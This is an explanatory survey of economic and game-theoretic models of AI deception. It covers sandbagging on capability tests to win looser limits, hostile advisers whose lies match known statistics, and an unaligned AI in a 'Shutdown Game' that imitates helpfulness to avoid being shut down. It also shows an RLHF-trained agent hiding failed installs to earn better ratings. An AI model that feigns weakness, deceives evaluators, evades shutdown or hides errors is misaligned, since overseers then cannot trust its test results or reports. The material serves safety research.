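In the first model, an AI system's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can carry out, and its information, meaning what it believes now and how much it will learn before it acts. The principal knows none of this. She commits to rules that attach rewards to the system's later actions or forbid some of them. The system then reports a type, for instance through its test scores, learns more about the situation, and acts.

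One system can pass for another only if it can do everything the other can do and is at least as well informed. Often neither of two systems can pass for the other, as when one is good at hacking and poor at chemistry and the other has the opposite strengths. But two systems with the same abilities can imitate each other whatever their goals, so good behaviour in a test doesn't by itself prove good intentions.

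A system can lie and then disobey, like the employee who claimed travel money and stayed at home. It might hide a dangerous skill during testing, receive broad permissions as a result, and then use the skill.

### A test score that sets a spending limit

The paper applies the framework to sandbagging, with the same squared losses as in the cheap-talk model. Suppose an AI system buys supplies for a company. The right amount to spend, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 million, and only the system learns it. The principal wants the system to spend θ, but the system wants to spend θ + b, where b is its bias. The system makes the purchase itself, and the principal can only cap its spending.

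The system's ability, c, is the largest purchase it can manage. It therefore spends θ + b, c or the cap, whichever is smallest.

If the principal knew the bias, she would set the cap at 1 − b, as long as b was no more than one half. A cap of a restrains the system whenever θ is above a − b. The system still spends too much when θ is between a − b and a, and the cap makes it spend too little when θ is between a and 1. These two ranges have lengths b and 1 − a, and the best cap makes them equal. If the system's ability is below 1 − b, she loses nothing by setting the cap at its ability.

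The paper assumes a continuous range of abilities, but two types are enough to show the problem. A weak system has ability 0.6 and bias 0.1, and a strong one has ability 1 and bias 0.5. If the principal knew each system's ability and bias, she would cap the weak one at 0.6 and the strong one at 0.5. Suppose she announces these caps and assigns them by test score.

If the strong system shows its ability, it gets a cap of 0.5 and spends 0.5 every time, because its payoff is never highest at a lower amount. Its average payoff is −0.333 and hers is −0.083, the same as if she spent half a million every time without any AI. If it scores 0.6 instead, it gets the looser cap, which raises its payoff to −0.243 and lowers hers to −0.088. It therefore feigns weakness, and she would be slightly better off not using it.

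The strong system that poses as weak gets about two thirds of its total gain from what it does after the test. A genuinely weak system would spend θ + 0.1 until it reached the cap. If the strong system had to spend the same amounts, its payoff would be only −0.302, but it goes back to aiming for θ + 0.5.

The principal avoided a worse outcome by limiting the weak system to what it had shown it could do. A cap of 0.9 would have made no difference to that system, which can't spend more than 0.6. But a strong system that feigned weakness could then have spent up to 0.9, and the principal's payoff from it would have been −0.142.

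### Why truthful caps must rise with ability

In this model, every system prefers a looser cap, and its cap depends on its score. It can get any score up to its true ability, but no higher. It will therefore show its full ability only if no lower score brings a looser cap, so caps must never tighten as scores rise. Under such a rule, a system gains nothing by underperforming.

The caps that the principal would choose with full knowledge may not have this property. In one of the paper's examples, bias equals 0.4 times ability, minus 0.1. The ideal cap rises with ability until both reach about 0.79, then falls to 0.70 for the most able system, whose ability is 1. If the principal used those caps, that system would do best to score 0.79.

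The paper proves that when bias rises with ability, testing does no better than a single cap for all systems. The principal would like to restrict the more able systems more tightly, but they would then hide their ability, so she has to treat all systems alike. In the example with two types, if both are equally common, the best single cap is 0.6. Lowering it to 0.5 would help her slightly with strong systems but hurt her more with weak ones. If four out of five systems were strong, she would lower it to about 0.55.

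The strong system no longer has any reason to hide its ability, since every score brings the same cap. She could even give it a reason to be honest by raising the cap very slightly for high scores. But she can't use what she learns to restrict the system, because it would go back to hiding its ability. She gets an honest score by promising not to act on it, just as the buyer got an honest cost report by paying 2 whatever the supplier reported.

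The loss from sandbagging depends heavily on the weak system's ability. Suppose that ability is 0.9 instead of 0.6, and both types are still equally common.

| Rule | Principal's payoff from the weak system | Her payoff from the strong system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps of 0.9 and 0.5, if both show their ability | −0.009 | −0.083 | −0.046 |
| The same caps, if the strong system feigns weakness | −0.009 | −0.142 | −0.075 |
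| One cap of 0.64 for both | −0.021 | −0.092 | −0.057 |

The common cap recovers more than half of what she would lose to sandbagging, but it also restricts a weak system that should have more freedom. The figure of 0.64 is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias among the systems that the cap restrains. She would choose the same cap if both systems could make any purchase and could lie only about their bias. The paper shows that in that case, if no system's bias exceeds the cap, she could not do better even with a menu of more complicated restrictions.

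The paper treats the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as rules of this kind, because they make deployment depend on capability tests. These policies require more safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, so a system benefits from a low score if the safeguards would stop it from achieving what it wants. The model suggests that a low score should not reassure developers with such rules much unless they have a separate reason to believe it. It doesn't suggest that they should loosen the rules for systems that score highly.

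### When abler systems are better aligned

Now suppose the weak system has a bias of 0.5 and the strong one 0.1. The ideal caps are then 0.5 for the weak system and 0.9 for the strong one, so the strong system would lose by pretending to be weak.

| | Cap for a score of 0.6 | Cap for a score of 1 | Strong system's payoff if it shows its ability | Its payoff if it feigns weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
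| Bias rises with ability | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.333 | −0.243 |
| Bias falls with ability | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.003 | −0.072 |

The weak system would also do better under the looser cap, but it can't pass the harder test. The principal therefore does as well as if she knew both types. The paper proves that this holds whenever bias falls as ability rises. More generally, it holds if the caps she would choose with full knowledge never fall as ability rises.

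Bias might also rise with ability at first and then fall. Suppose we add a middling system with ability 0.8 and bias 0.5, and a strong one with ability 1 and bias 0.1, to the original weak system. The ideal caps for the weak, middling and strong systems are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. If the three are equally common, the principal does best to give the first two a cap of 0.6 and the strong one 0.9. The middling system gets more freedom than she would like because it could pass for the weak one. It can't pass for the strong one, so she can safely give a cap of 0.9 to a system that scores 1.

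For the general case, the paper plots squared bias against ability and replaces the graph with the never-rising curve that has the smallest average squared difference from it. The curve must also be consistent with each system's limit on what it can do. The best cap is then 1 minus the square root of the curve's height. This flattens the caps over just the ranges of ability where systems would otherwise sandbag.

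### How much the sandbagging result assumes

The principal can trust the strong system in these examples only because she already knows that able systems have little bias. A high score proves only that a system is able. If some systems with ability 1 had a bias of 0.1 and others a bias of 0.5, she could not tell from a pass on the hardest test which kind she had. Developers are often most uncertain about how biased an able system is, so the encouraging half of the result assumes that much of the problem is already solved. The discouraging half is more robust, because an able system can always imitate a weak one.

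The paper is labelled "Preliminary; comments welcome" and describes its applications as deliberately stylised. The sandbagging model assumes that every system observes θ perfectly, is never biased towards spending too little, and has squared losses. It considers only caps on action, which according to the paper are not always the best possible restrictions, although they came close in simulations. The model also assumes that the principal keeps her promises, because a strong system with a large bias would hide its ability if it expected her to lower the cap after seeing its score.

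For the model to apply, a system's test scores must depend on the permissions they lead to, whether because the system foresees those permissions or because training selected for such behaviour. The system doesn't need human-like desires, since a bias of 0.5 can merely describe how it tends to choose.

In one of Tian's examples, the principal can also make payments, and the agent can understate its type but not overstate it. If the level of control never falls as the reported type rises, suitable payments can again remove the gain from understating the type. The rule about rising permissions therefore applies to more than spending caps.

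*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) derives sandbagging from a simpler rule. An agent that prefers dangerous responses takes a series of tests, each of which measures how dangerous its response is. If its total score reaches a fixed limit, the testers shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise they release it, and it acts unsupervised for a further period.

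In one simulation by Dyer and colleagues, the agent faces 50 tests and the limit on its total score is 200. The most dangerous action scores 78.4 on average and the safest 2.4, so choosing the most dangerous action three times would usually exceed the limit and eliminate the agent. If it survives, taking that action in 100 unsupervised rounds is worth about 7,840 to it. It therefore switches early to the safest action and mostly sticks with it. With a limit of 1,000, it chooses the most dangerous action for the first five to ten tests and then becomes more careful. Dyer and colleagues use the sequence of scores to construct a statistical test that tries to distinguish this behaviour from a real lack of ability.

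They assume the agent is misaligned, and the testers can't change the limit in response to its behaviour. The agent does better by hiding its abilities whenever the unsupervised period is valuable enough. In the spending model, by contrast, the principal knows that systems may sandbag and can choose caps that give them no reason to.

She might also try to make hiding harder. Dyer and colleagues describe work by Tice and others, who prompted or trained language models to sandbag. They then added small random changes to the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and this sometimes improved the models' scores. Suppose such a method exposed a strong system feigning weakness some of the time in the first example, where the caps are 0.6 and 0.5. Giving the system the cap of 0.5 when she caught it would not deter it, because it would have got that cap by being honest. If she forbade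 it to spend anything, its payoff would be −1.083, and an 11 per cent chance of exposure would be enough to make it show its ability. She would have to be confident that the method rarely misidentified weak systems as feigning.

### Lies that fit the known totals

An AI that gives advice may be impossible to test in this way, because nobody yet knows the right answers. *Friend or Foe* considers what a principal can do if she at least has good records. Suppose a doctor knows that 40 per cent of patients with a certain condition need a risky treatment and that it would harm the other 60 per cent. She gains 1 for each patient she treats who needs it, loses 1 for each she treats who doesn't, and gets 0 for each she leaves untreated. If she can't tell the patients apart, she does best to treat nobody, since treating everybody would give her an average of −0.2 per patient.

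She now asks an AI about an attribute that might help, such as a gene that 40 per cent of the patients carry. The AI reports what share of carriers and what share of non-carriers need treatment, and she treats each group if its reported share is at least half. The AI knows the truth and wants either exactly what she wants or the opposite.

Suppose the carriers are exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, so she treats the carriers and earns 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI says that no carriers need treatment and that two thirds of non-carriers do. Non-carriers are 60 per cent of patients, so this report implies that 40 per cent of all patients need treatment, which agrees with her records. She treats all the non-carriers, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

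Her records do rule out some lies. To get a group treated, the AI must claim that at least half of the group needs treatment. If the group contains a share s of all patients, the claim implies that at least s/2 of all patients need treatment. Her records show that only 40 per cent do, so the AI cannot persuade her to treat a group containing more than 80 per cent of patients.

The loss of 0.6 also depends on the gene perfectly predicting who needs treatment. If the gene were unrelated to need, the same lie would still lead her to treat the non-carriers, but 40 per cent of them would benefit and she would earn −0.12. The model assumes the worst case for both the AI's report and the unknown truth, so it gives a limit on the damage rather than a forecast.

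### Showing the AI only rare groups

The doctor can ask about an attribute that only 10 per cent of patients have, rather than a gene that 40 per cent carry, and tell the AI nothing else about the patients. An aligned AI can then help her treat up to 10 per cent of patients correctly. A hostile one can get those same 10 per cent treated wrongly, but it can't affect the other 90 per cent, because claims that did so would contradict her records. The table shows how her best and worst payoffs change with the size of the smaller group.

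| Share of patients with the attribute | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No attribute revealed | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Up to 20 per cent, each gain in the best case costs her the same amount in the worst case. At 20 per cent, the larger group shrinks to 80 per cent of patients, and a hostile AI can now get that group treated instead. The worst case suddenly doubles from −0.2 to −0.4. (For attributes between 20 and 40 per cent, the paper's worked example gives a worse figure, which would be −0.7 at 30 per cent. But only 60 per cent of patients can be treated wrongly, and the paper's general formula gives the −0.5 shown here.)

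How much she should reveal depends on how likely she thinks the AI is to be hostile. If she puts the probability below one third, she should choose an attribute that 40 per cent of patients have. Between one third and one half, she should choose one that just under 20 per cent have. Above one half, she should not consult the AI at all.

If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the hostile AI has fewer credible lies. Suppose 30 per cent need treatment and the attribute also picks out 30 per cent. To get the other 70 per cent treated, the AI would have to claim that at least 35 per cent of the population needed treatment, which the doctor knows to be false. The worst case is therefore −0.3, and any gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case. The doctor should use such an attribute if the AI is more likely to be aligned than hostile, and otherwise reveal nothing.

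She may have separate records for different kinds of patient, such as age groups. *Friend or Foe* gives an example with two groups, in which 65 and 52 per cent of patients need treatment. As she becomes more suspicious, she limits the AI's influence first in the group whose rate is further from one half. She would do this in the 65 per cent group once the probability of a hostile AI passed about 13 per cent, but in the 52 per cent group only at about 48 per cent. She waits longer in the 52 per cent group because, to block the larger lies there, she has to confine the AI's influence to 4 per cent of patients, and so loses most of the benefit.

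The doctor can improve these terms if she knows something about how informative an attribute could be. Suppose 30 per cent of patients need treatment, and she can find an attribute that might prove a patient needs it but could never prove a patient doesn't. She knows, say, that at least 16 per cent of the patients in any group the attribute defines will need treatment. A hostile AI can still direct her to the wrong group, but some of the patients there will benefit. If the attribute picks out 16 per cent of patients, her best payoff is about 0.16 and her worst about −0.11. This makes the AI worth consulting even when it is as likely to be hostile as aligned. With the best choice of attribute, it remains worth consulting until it is about 71 per cent likely to be hostile.

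These limits on damage hold only if the doctor has accurate records of how many patients need treatment and how many have each attribute. She also needs a wide enough choice of attributes to find ones shared by the right number of patients. If her estimate of 40 per cent were wrong, a hostile AI might be able to tell lies that she thought she had ruled out.

In the model, she also follows any report that agrees with her records. She allows for a hostile AI when she decides what to reveal, but not when she hears its report. She has no prior probabilities for how the attribute relates to the need for treatment, so she can't use Bayes' rule to work out how suspicious she should be of a particular report. The model therefore shows that the lie controls her decision, but not whether she believes it.

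*Friend or Foe* leaves partly aligned AI and repeated decisions by the principal for later work. If the doctor treated patients in stages, the early results would show whether the AI had directed her to the right group. A hostile AI would then have to choose, as the enemy adviser does, between doing harm now and keeping her trust until it could do more harm.

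## How do causal models of games define deception by an AI?

In *Friend or Foe*, a hostile AI's lie controls what the doctor does, whether or not she believes it. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define deception in terms of this kind of control. They compare what a receiver does with what she would have done if she had seen the truth. They leave out beliefs and intentions because people disagree about whether AI systems have either. Later work in the same framework includes both, but defines them by how an agent behaves.

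### A game drawn as a graph

The main example is the Shutdown Game. An AI is equally likely to be aligned with a human's wishes or unaligned, and only the AI knows which. The AI either helps or refuses, and the human sees what it does and then shuts it down or lets it run.

Ward and colleagues draw the game as a graph, with nodes for the AI's type, each player's decision and each player's payoff. An arrow into a decision shows what the player can see when making it. Any other arrow shows that one thing affects another. Arrows run from the AI's type to its decision and from its decision to the human's, but not from the type to the human's decision, because she can't see the type. Later papers call this kind of model a structural causal game. Its advantage is that one can add or remove an arrow and work out how the players would then behave.

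Let V be 1 if the AI is aligned and −1 if it is not, and let D be 1 if it helps and −1 if it refuses. The AI's payoff is V × D, plus 10 if it survives or minus 10 if the human shuts it down. An aligned AI therefore slightly prefers to help and an unaligned one slightly prefers to refuse, but surviving matters far more to the payoff of either.

| AI's type | Helps and survives | Helps, but human shuts it down | Refuses and survives | Refuses, and human shuts it down |
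|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 11 | −9 | 9 | −11 |
| Unaligned | 9 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

The human gains 1 if she lets an aligned AI run or shuts down an unaligned one, and otherwise loses 1.

Suppose she shuts down every AI that refuses and lets an AI run if it helps. An unaligned AI then gets −9 if it reveals its type by refusing and 9 if it imitates an aligned AI by helping, so it helps. Since both types help, a helpful AI is still as likely to be aligned as not, and she gains nothing by shutting it down. Her policy and the AI's form a pooling equilibrium, in which her average payoff is zero.

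### Influence, signalling and deception

Ward and colleagues define deception in three steps, starting with the incentive to influence. At an equilibrium, a player has an incentive to influence something if a worse policy for that player would have made that thing turn out differently, once the other players had adopted their best responses to that policy. In the Shutdown Game, one such policy is for the AI to help only when it is aligned. The human would then shut down the half of AIs that refused to help, whereas in equilibrium she shuts down none, so the AI has an incentive to influence her decision.

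The AI might influence the human's decision through bribery or force instead of information. To check, Ward and colleagues ask what she would do if she saw the AI's type, which means adding an arrow from the type to her decision. She would let aligned AIs run and shut down unaligned ones, whatever they did. Since the AI would then have no influence, all its influence in the original game must come from what she can or can't infer about its type. In such cases, they say the AI has an incentive to signal its type. "Signal" is slightly misleading, because their definition also covers an AI that gains by keeping her ignorant.

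The AI has an incentive to deceive her about its type if it has an incentive to signal its type and she acts differently than she would if she saw that type. In equilibrium she lets every AI run, but she would shut down half of them if she could see their types, so the AI has an incentive to deceive her.

These definitions miss some cases of deception. If an AI could also bribe the human, it could still influence her when she could see its type. Under the definitions, it would then have no incentive to signal, and so none to deceive, even if it was also hiding its type. Ward and colleagues note that it is unclear how to separate these two kinds of influence without modelling beliefs explicitly.

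### What counts as a truthful policy

A policy is truthful about the AI's type if, whichever best response the human chooses, she acts as though she had seen the type. Ward and colleagues prove that in a two-player game, an AI with an incentive to signal its type has an incentive to deceive if and only if its policy is not truthful.

One direction of the proof is immediate, since a truthful policy leaves her behaviour as it would be if she saw the type. For the other direction, suppose that in equilibrium she acts as she might if she saw the type, and so does as well as she could with full knowledge. Any other best response must do equally well, so she might have chosen it with full knowledge too, and the policy is therefore truthful. This argument can fail with three or more players, because a policy might convey the truth given how everyone actually responds, but not if some of them switched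 to other, equally good responses.

Ward and colleagues also prove that the human does best with a truthful AI if the AI's action affects her payoff only by affecting her decision. In the Shutdown Game, she would average 1 with a truthful AI instead of zero. The game meets the condition because, oddly, the AI's help is worth nothing to her. If help were worth 3 to her, she would average 3 when every AI helped, but only 2.5 if unaligned AIs honestly refused and she shut them down.

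Truthfulness in this sense depends on what the receiver does, not on what the words mean. The analyst with lying costs inflates every forecast, but the investor corrects for it and acts exactly as if he had seen θ, so her policy is truthful. The adviser who names the right interval never says anything false, but her client would have invested a different share if he had seen θ, so she has an incentive to deceive him.

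The definition also covers cases where the AI's reward doesn't depend on what the human believes. Ward and colleagues adapt an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which an AI knows whether a diamond is still in a vault. The AI is rewarded only for accurate predictions, and the most accurate ones are coordinates too precise for the human to understand. It could say plainly whether the diamond is there, but it would get no reward for that, so it reports the coordinates. The human has to guess, and she is right half the time. Under the definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive her, although it gains nothing from her mistakes.

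In another example, the AI conceals something it doesn't know itself. An AI in a nuclear command system wants to prevent a launch under any circumstances, while the human wants to launch only if an enemy attack is coming. The AI can pass on or withhold a report on whether one is coming, but it hasn't read the report. If the human initially gives an attack a 30 per cent chance, she won't launch without the report, so the AI withholds it. If she gives an attack a 70 per cent chance, she would launch without the report, so the AI passes it on, which reduces the chance of a launch to 70 per cent. Ward and colleagues find an incentive to deceive in the first case but not the second, although the AI's goal and its knowledge of the report are the same in both.

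Ward and colleagues see this breadth as both a strength and a weakness. A guarantee that an AI has no incentive to deceive in their sense would rule out much, but the definition groups together behaviour that most people would want to distinguish. One could instead require only honesty, meaning that the AI accurately signals what it has observed. The AI that withheld an unread report would then not count as deceptive. But an honest system could still mislead people by manipulating its own beliefs, so they base their definition on truth.

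### When most AIs are unaligned

The equilibrium in the Shutdown Game relies on the human being indifferent about whether to let a helpful AI run, which she is when there are equal numbers of aligned and unaligned AIs. If only 20 per cent of AIs were aligned and every AI helped, four out of five helpful AIs would be unaligned and she would shut them all down. Unaligned AIs would then stop helping, since their payoff is −9 for refusing and −11 for helping. But if only aligned AIs helped, she would let them run, and unaligned AIs would go back to imitating them.

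The only equilibrium is mixed. Aligned AIs always help, and unaligned AIs help with a probability x that leaves the human indifferent about whether to shut down a helpful AI. This requires

0.2 = 0.8x

so x is 1/4. The human lets a helpful AI run with a probability y that leaves unaligned AIs indifferent between helping and refusing:

−1 + 10y − 10(1 − y) = −9

which gives y = 1/10. An unaligned AI therefore imitates an aligned one a quarter of the time, and the human shuts down nine out of ten AIs that help.

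The next table gives the outcome for other shares of aligned AIs, assuming that aligned AIs always help.

| Share of AIs that are aligned | How often an unaligned AI helps | How often the human lets a helpful AI run | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 10% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 67% | 10% | 0.2 |
| 50% | Always | 10% or more | 0 |
| 80% | Always | Always | 0.6 |

If the AIs were honest, she would average 1 in every row. As it is, she does no better than if she couldn't see what the AI did and treated all AIs alike. At 20 per cent, for instance, she would also average 0.6 by shutting down every AI.

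Unaligned AIs gain nothing from imitation at 20 per cent either, since each averages −9, the same as it would get by refusing. The human and the aligned AIs are worse off, with the aligned AIs averaging −7 instead of 11.

By Ward and colleagues' definition, the AI still has an incentive to deceive. Honesty is no longer an inferior policy, but other policies are. For example, if aligned AIs refused and unaligned ones helped, the human would learn each AI's type and behave differently. An "incentive to deceive" in their sense therefore means that the AI's choice of policy affects what the human can infer, and that the chosen policy keeps her from acting as she would if she knew the truth, whether or not the AI gains by deceiving her.

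### An equilibrium in which nobody helps

When at least half of AIs are aligned, there is also a pooling equilibrium in which both types refuse. The human lets them run, but she would shut down any AI that helped, because she would take its help as a sign that it was unaligned. Aligned AIs get 9 by refusing and would get −9 by helping, so they refuse. The human's suspicion is absurd, but it is never tested because no AI ever helps.

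In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test for ruling out such equilibria, the Intuitive Criterion, in the paper that inspired the Shutdown Game. In their version, a man who is either weak or strong has beer or quiche for breakfast, and an opponent who sees his choice decides whether to fight him. Wolitzky (2024) explains the test in *Lecture 3*. After an unexpected action, the receiver should rule out any type that couldn't have gained by taking it. An unaligned AI gets 11 by refusing and would get at most 9 by helping. An aligned AI gets 9 by refusing and might get 11 by helping. Only an aligned AI could gain by helping, so the human should let a helpful AI run. Aligned AIs would then start to help, so the original equilibrium would no longer hold.

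The equilibrium in which both types of AI help the human passes the test. An aligned AI would lose by refusing, whatever the human did in response, so the human can reasonably conclude that an AI that refuses is unaligned.

Cho and Kreps justified their criterion by imagining a speech in which the sender explains why its surprising action proves what type it is. Wolitzky reports an objection, the Stiglitz critique, that if players can make such speeches, the speeches should be part of the game. He also describes an alternative by Tommaso Denti that needs no speeches. Suppose the opponent in the breakfast game must pay a small amount to see what the man is having. If everyone had the same breakfast, she would learn nothing by looking, so she wouldn't pay. Weak men would then go back to quiche. In equilibrium, strong men always drink beer, and just enough weak men have quiche to make it worth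 her while to look. As the cost of looking falls towards zero, so does the share of weak men who have quiche, and the outcome approaches the one that Cho and Kreps selected.

### Belief and intention as patterns of behaviour

An AI that makes accurate but unreadable predictions doesn't seem to deceive anyone in the ordinary sense, since it doesn't intend to mislead. A later definition requires intention, which excludes this case. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) present this definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* and test two ways of training an agent not to deceive.

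They illustrate it with a War Game, which we can picture as a garrison facing an enemy general. The garrison is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the garrison knows which. It defends its position or retreats. The general sees this and decides whether to attack. He gets 1 if he attacks a weak garrison or leaves a strong one alone, and otherwise nothing. The garrison gets 2 if he doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

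In equilibrium, the garrison always defends, and the general attacks only if the garrison retreats. A weak garrison gets 2 if it defends and 1 if it retreats and is attacked.

Sahbane and colleagues say that an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false. When a weak garrison defends, the general holds back, as he would if he had seen that the garrison was strong. If he had seen that it was weak, he would have attacked. By this definition, he falsely believes that the garrison is strong.

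Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on what it would do if that outcome were guaranteed. If the general were certain not to attack, a weak garrison would retreat, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. It defends only to prevent an attack, so it intentionally causes the general not to attack.

One agent deceives another about a proposition if the first agent intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the first agent doesn't believe it. A weak garrison that defends meets all three conditions.

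The last condition requires only that the deceiver not believe the falsehood, so the deceiver need not know the truth. A weak garrison doesn't believe that it is strong, but by the same behavioural test it doesn't believe that it is weak either, because it would defend in both cases. A successful bluffer has to behave as though its secret made no difference, so a test based on behaviour can't easily show that it knows the secret. The definition avoids this problem because it doesn't require such knowledge, but for the same reason it can also cover an agent that misleads people about something it knows nothing about.

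### Two ways to train a player not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues trained an agent to play the garrison and looked for ways to stop it from learning to bluff. The general followed a fixed policy of always attacking after a retreat and never after a defence. Without any safeguard, the agent learned to defend every time.

The paper's first remedy, called path-specific objectives, removes the arrow from the garrison's decision to the general's during training. The garrison then learns as though its actions couldn't affect whether the general attacks, so it does what suits its type, defending when strong and retreating when weak. In the actual game, this honesty lowers its average payoff from 2.9 to 2.8, because the general attacks whenever the garrison is weak.

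However, this also stops the agent from learning to influence others at all, even by teaching them or coordinating with them. Sahbane and colleagues show this with a second game, in which the agent sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 and reports a number to a partner, who bets on what the agent saw. The agent usually gains when he bets correctly. One time in ten, however, it can gain more if he bets on the next number up (or on 0 if the true number is 2), so it does best to report truthfully nine times out of ten and misreport the rest of the time. The partner still does best to follow the reports, since they are far more reliable than a guess.

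In this game, the agent can gain only by affecting the partner's bet, so with the arrow removed, every policy is equally good for it and it learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues record the result as "not deceptive" but with poor performance. If such an agent reported numbers at random and the partner kept following it, the partner would win one bet in three, compared with nine in ten with the deceptive agent.

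Their other remedy, shielding, leaves the game as it is but checks what the agent learns. It starts from a policy known to be safe. Whenever training produces a new policy, a program tests whether the agent would deceive the other player in any possible situation. If so, the program rejects the policy. Otherwise the agent adopts it, and it becomes the standard for judging the next one.

| | War Game | Number game |
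|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, with the highest payoff | Deceptive, with the highest payoff |
| Path-specific objectives | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but learns nothing |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

Shielding did better, but the games are tiny. The War Game has only two possible situations and the number game has six, few enough to work out the best policies on paper. Sahbane and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They note that checking every situation may be impossible in realistic problems, that each game lasts a single step, and that they don't know whether shielding reliably finds good policies. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from.

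Two further requirements seem at least as hard to meet outside such games. The program has to be told which proposition to check, so it would miss deception about anything its designers hadn't listed. It also needs a complete model of the game, including everyone's payoffs, to work out what each player would do if they knew more. Developers don't have that information for an AI system whose goals are unknown.

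### Can someone who knows the odds be deceived?

The general in the War Game makes no mistake in reasoning. He knows that every garrison defends, so when he sees one defend, he still correctly gives it a 90 per cent chance of being strong. He would have made the same estimate, and held back, if he had seen nothing. Sahbane and colleagues nevertheless say that he falsely believes a weak garrison is strong.

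Sobel's definition also counts the weak garrison's defence as deceptive, because a retreat would have revealed the truth. Those who think a receiver can "price in" a lie, however, would say the general has done so. The behavioural definition agrees with Sobel, but on the grounds that the general acts on his 90 per cent, which it therefore treats as a plain belief.

A person's beliefs then depend on the stakes. If the general must decide without seeing what the garrison does, he holds back under the original payoffs, so he counts as believing that the garrison is strong. If defeating a weak garrison were worth 10 to him instead of 1, he would attack, since a 10 per cent chance of 10 is better than a 90 per cent chance of 1. He would then count as believing that the garrison was weak, even though he would still think it 90 per cent likely to be strong.

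The Shutdown Game with 20 per cent aligned AIs raises a similar difficulty. When an AI helps, the human thinks it equally likely to be aligned or unaligned, and chooses at random whether to shut it down. If an unaligned AI helps and she lets it run, it has deceived her, because she acts as she would if it were aligned. If she shuts it down, it has not deceived her, because she acts as she would if she knew the truth. Whether the AI has deceived her therefore depends on her random choice, even though its action and her estimate are the same in both cases.

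The behavioural definition is in effect a test of whether the receiver's ignorance led to the wrong decision. This is close to what Sobel calls damage, with intention added. It may be the right thing to measure in a safety test, since a developer can observe decisions and has most reason to worry about the wrong ones. But it can't support the stronger claim that an AI has changed what somebody thinks. That would require comparing the receiver's probabilities after the message with those before it, or with those they would have had after a different message.

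### Dropping intention but keeping belief

*AI Deception* takes another approach. The survey avoids any claim about what an AI intends, but unlike Ward and colleagues it refers directly to beliefs. An AI's signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver's resulting action actually or potentially benefits the AI.
- The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes, allowing for ordinary limits on reasoning.
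- The receiver's belief differs from the AI's own.

The three definitions agree about the bluffs in the Shutdown and War Games but not about the two stranger cases.

| Case | Ward and colleagues: incentive to deceive? | Sahbane and colleagues: deception? | *AI Deception*: deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unaligned AI helps, and the human lets it run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weak garrison defends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
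| An AI makes accurate predictions that nobody can read | Yes | No | No |
| An AI withholds an unread report, and the human doesn't launch | Yes | Yes, if an attack is coming | No |

The AI that predicts where the diamond is would do the same whatever the human guessed, so it doesn't intend her mistake, and it doesn't benefit from it either. The AI that withholds the report does so to prevent a launch. If an attack is coming, the human acts as though it were not, and the AI has no belief about whether one is coming, so the conditions in Sahbane and colleagues' version are met. The conditions in the survey's version are not met, because neither the AI nor the human has read the report and their beliefs about it needn't differ.

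Oddly, the survey's last condition can be met even when the receiver's belief is true, because it compares that belief with the AI's belief, not with the facts. The survey explicitly allows this. Suppose a delivery AI wrongly thinks a bridge is closed, but tells a driver it is open so that he will set off. The AI has tried and failed to mislead him, but by this definition it has deceived him. By the behavioural definition it hasn't, because he believes nothing false.

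The survey also doesn't specify how far apart the two beliefs must be. A strong garrison knows that it is strong, while the general gives this only a 90 per cent chance. If any difference were enough, a strong garrison would deceive him simply by defending itself.

The survey distinguishes deception from error without relying on intention. It suggests three observable signs that a false output is part of a strategy: the output becomes more likely as its benefit to the AI increases, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes what receivers believe and do. A tester can look for these signs without a complete graph of the game, but still has to know what counts as a benefit to the AI.

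## Can the way an AI is scored make misreporting its best policy?

To spot strategic falsehoods by the survey's method, a tester has to know what benefits the AI. In training, the developer decides what benefits the AI by setting its score. In most of the models so far, the AI's goals conflicted with its principal's. A developer who wants only good work can create such a conflict by accident if her score rewards looking good or sounding confident.

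### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a program learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what this training produces when the people see only part of what the model did.

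In their main example, an AI agent installs software. It first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for programming its graphics chips. Success adds 10 to the user's total and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a standard instruction that discards error messages, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves no trace. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the user dislikes failures being hidden.

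The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver, the agent either stopped there, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. If she thinks these equally likely, she values the log at −2. A log that shows the error is worth −4, so she prefers the hidden failure, although it is the worse outcome.

The next table assumes that the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. "Suspicion" is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when only the driver appears in the log.

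| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

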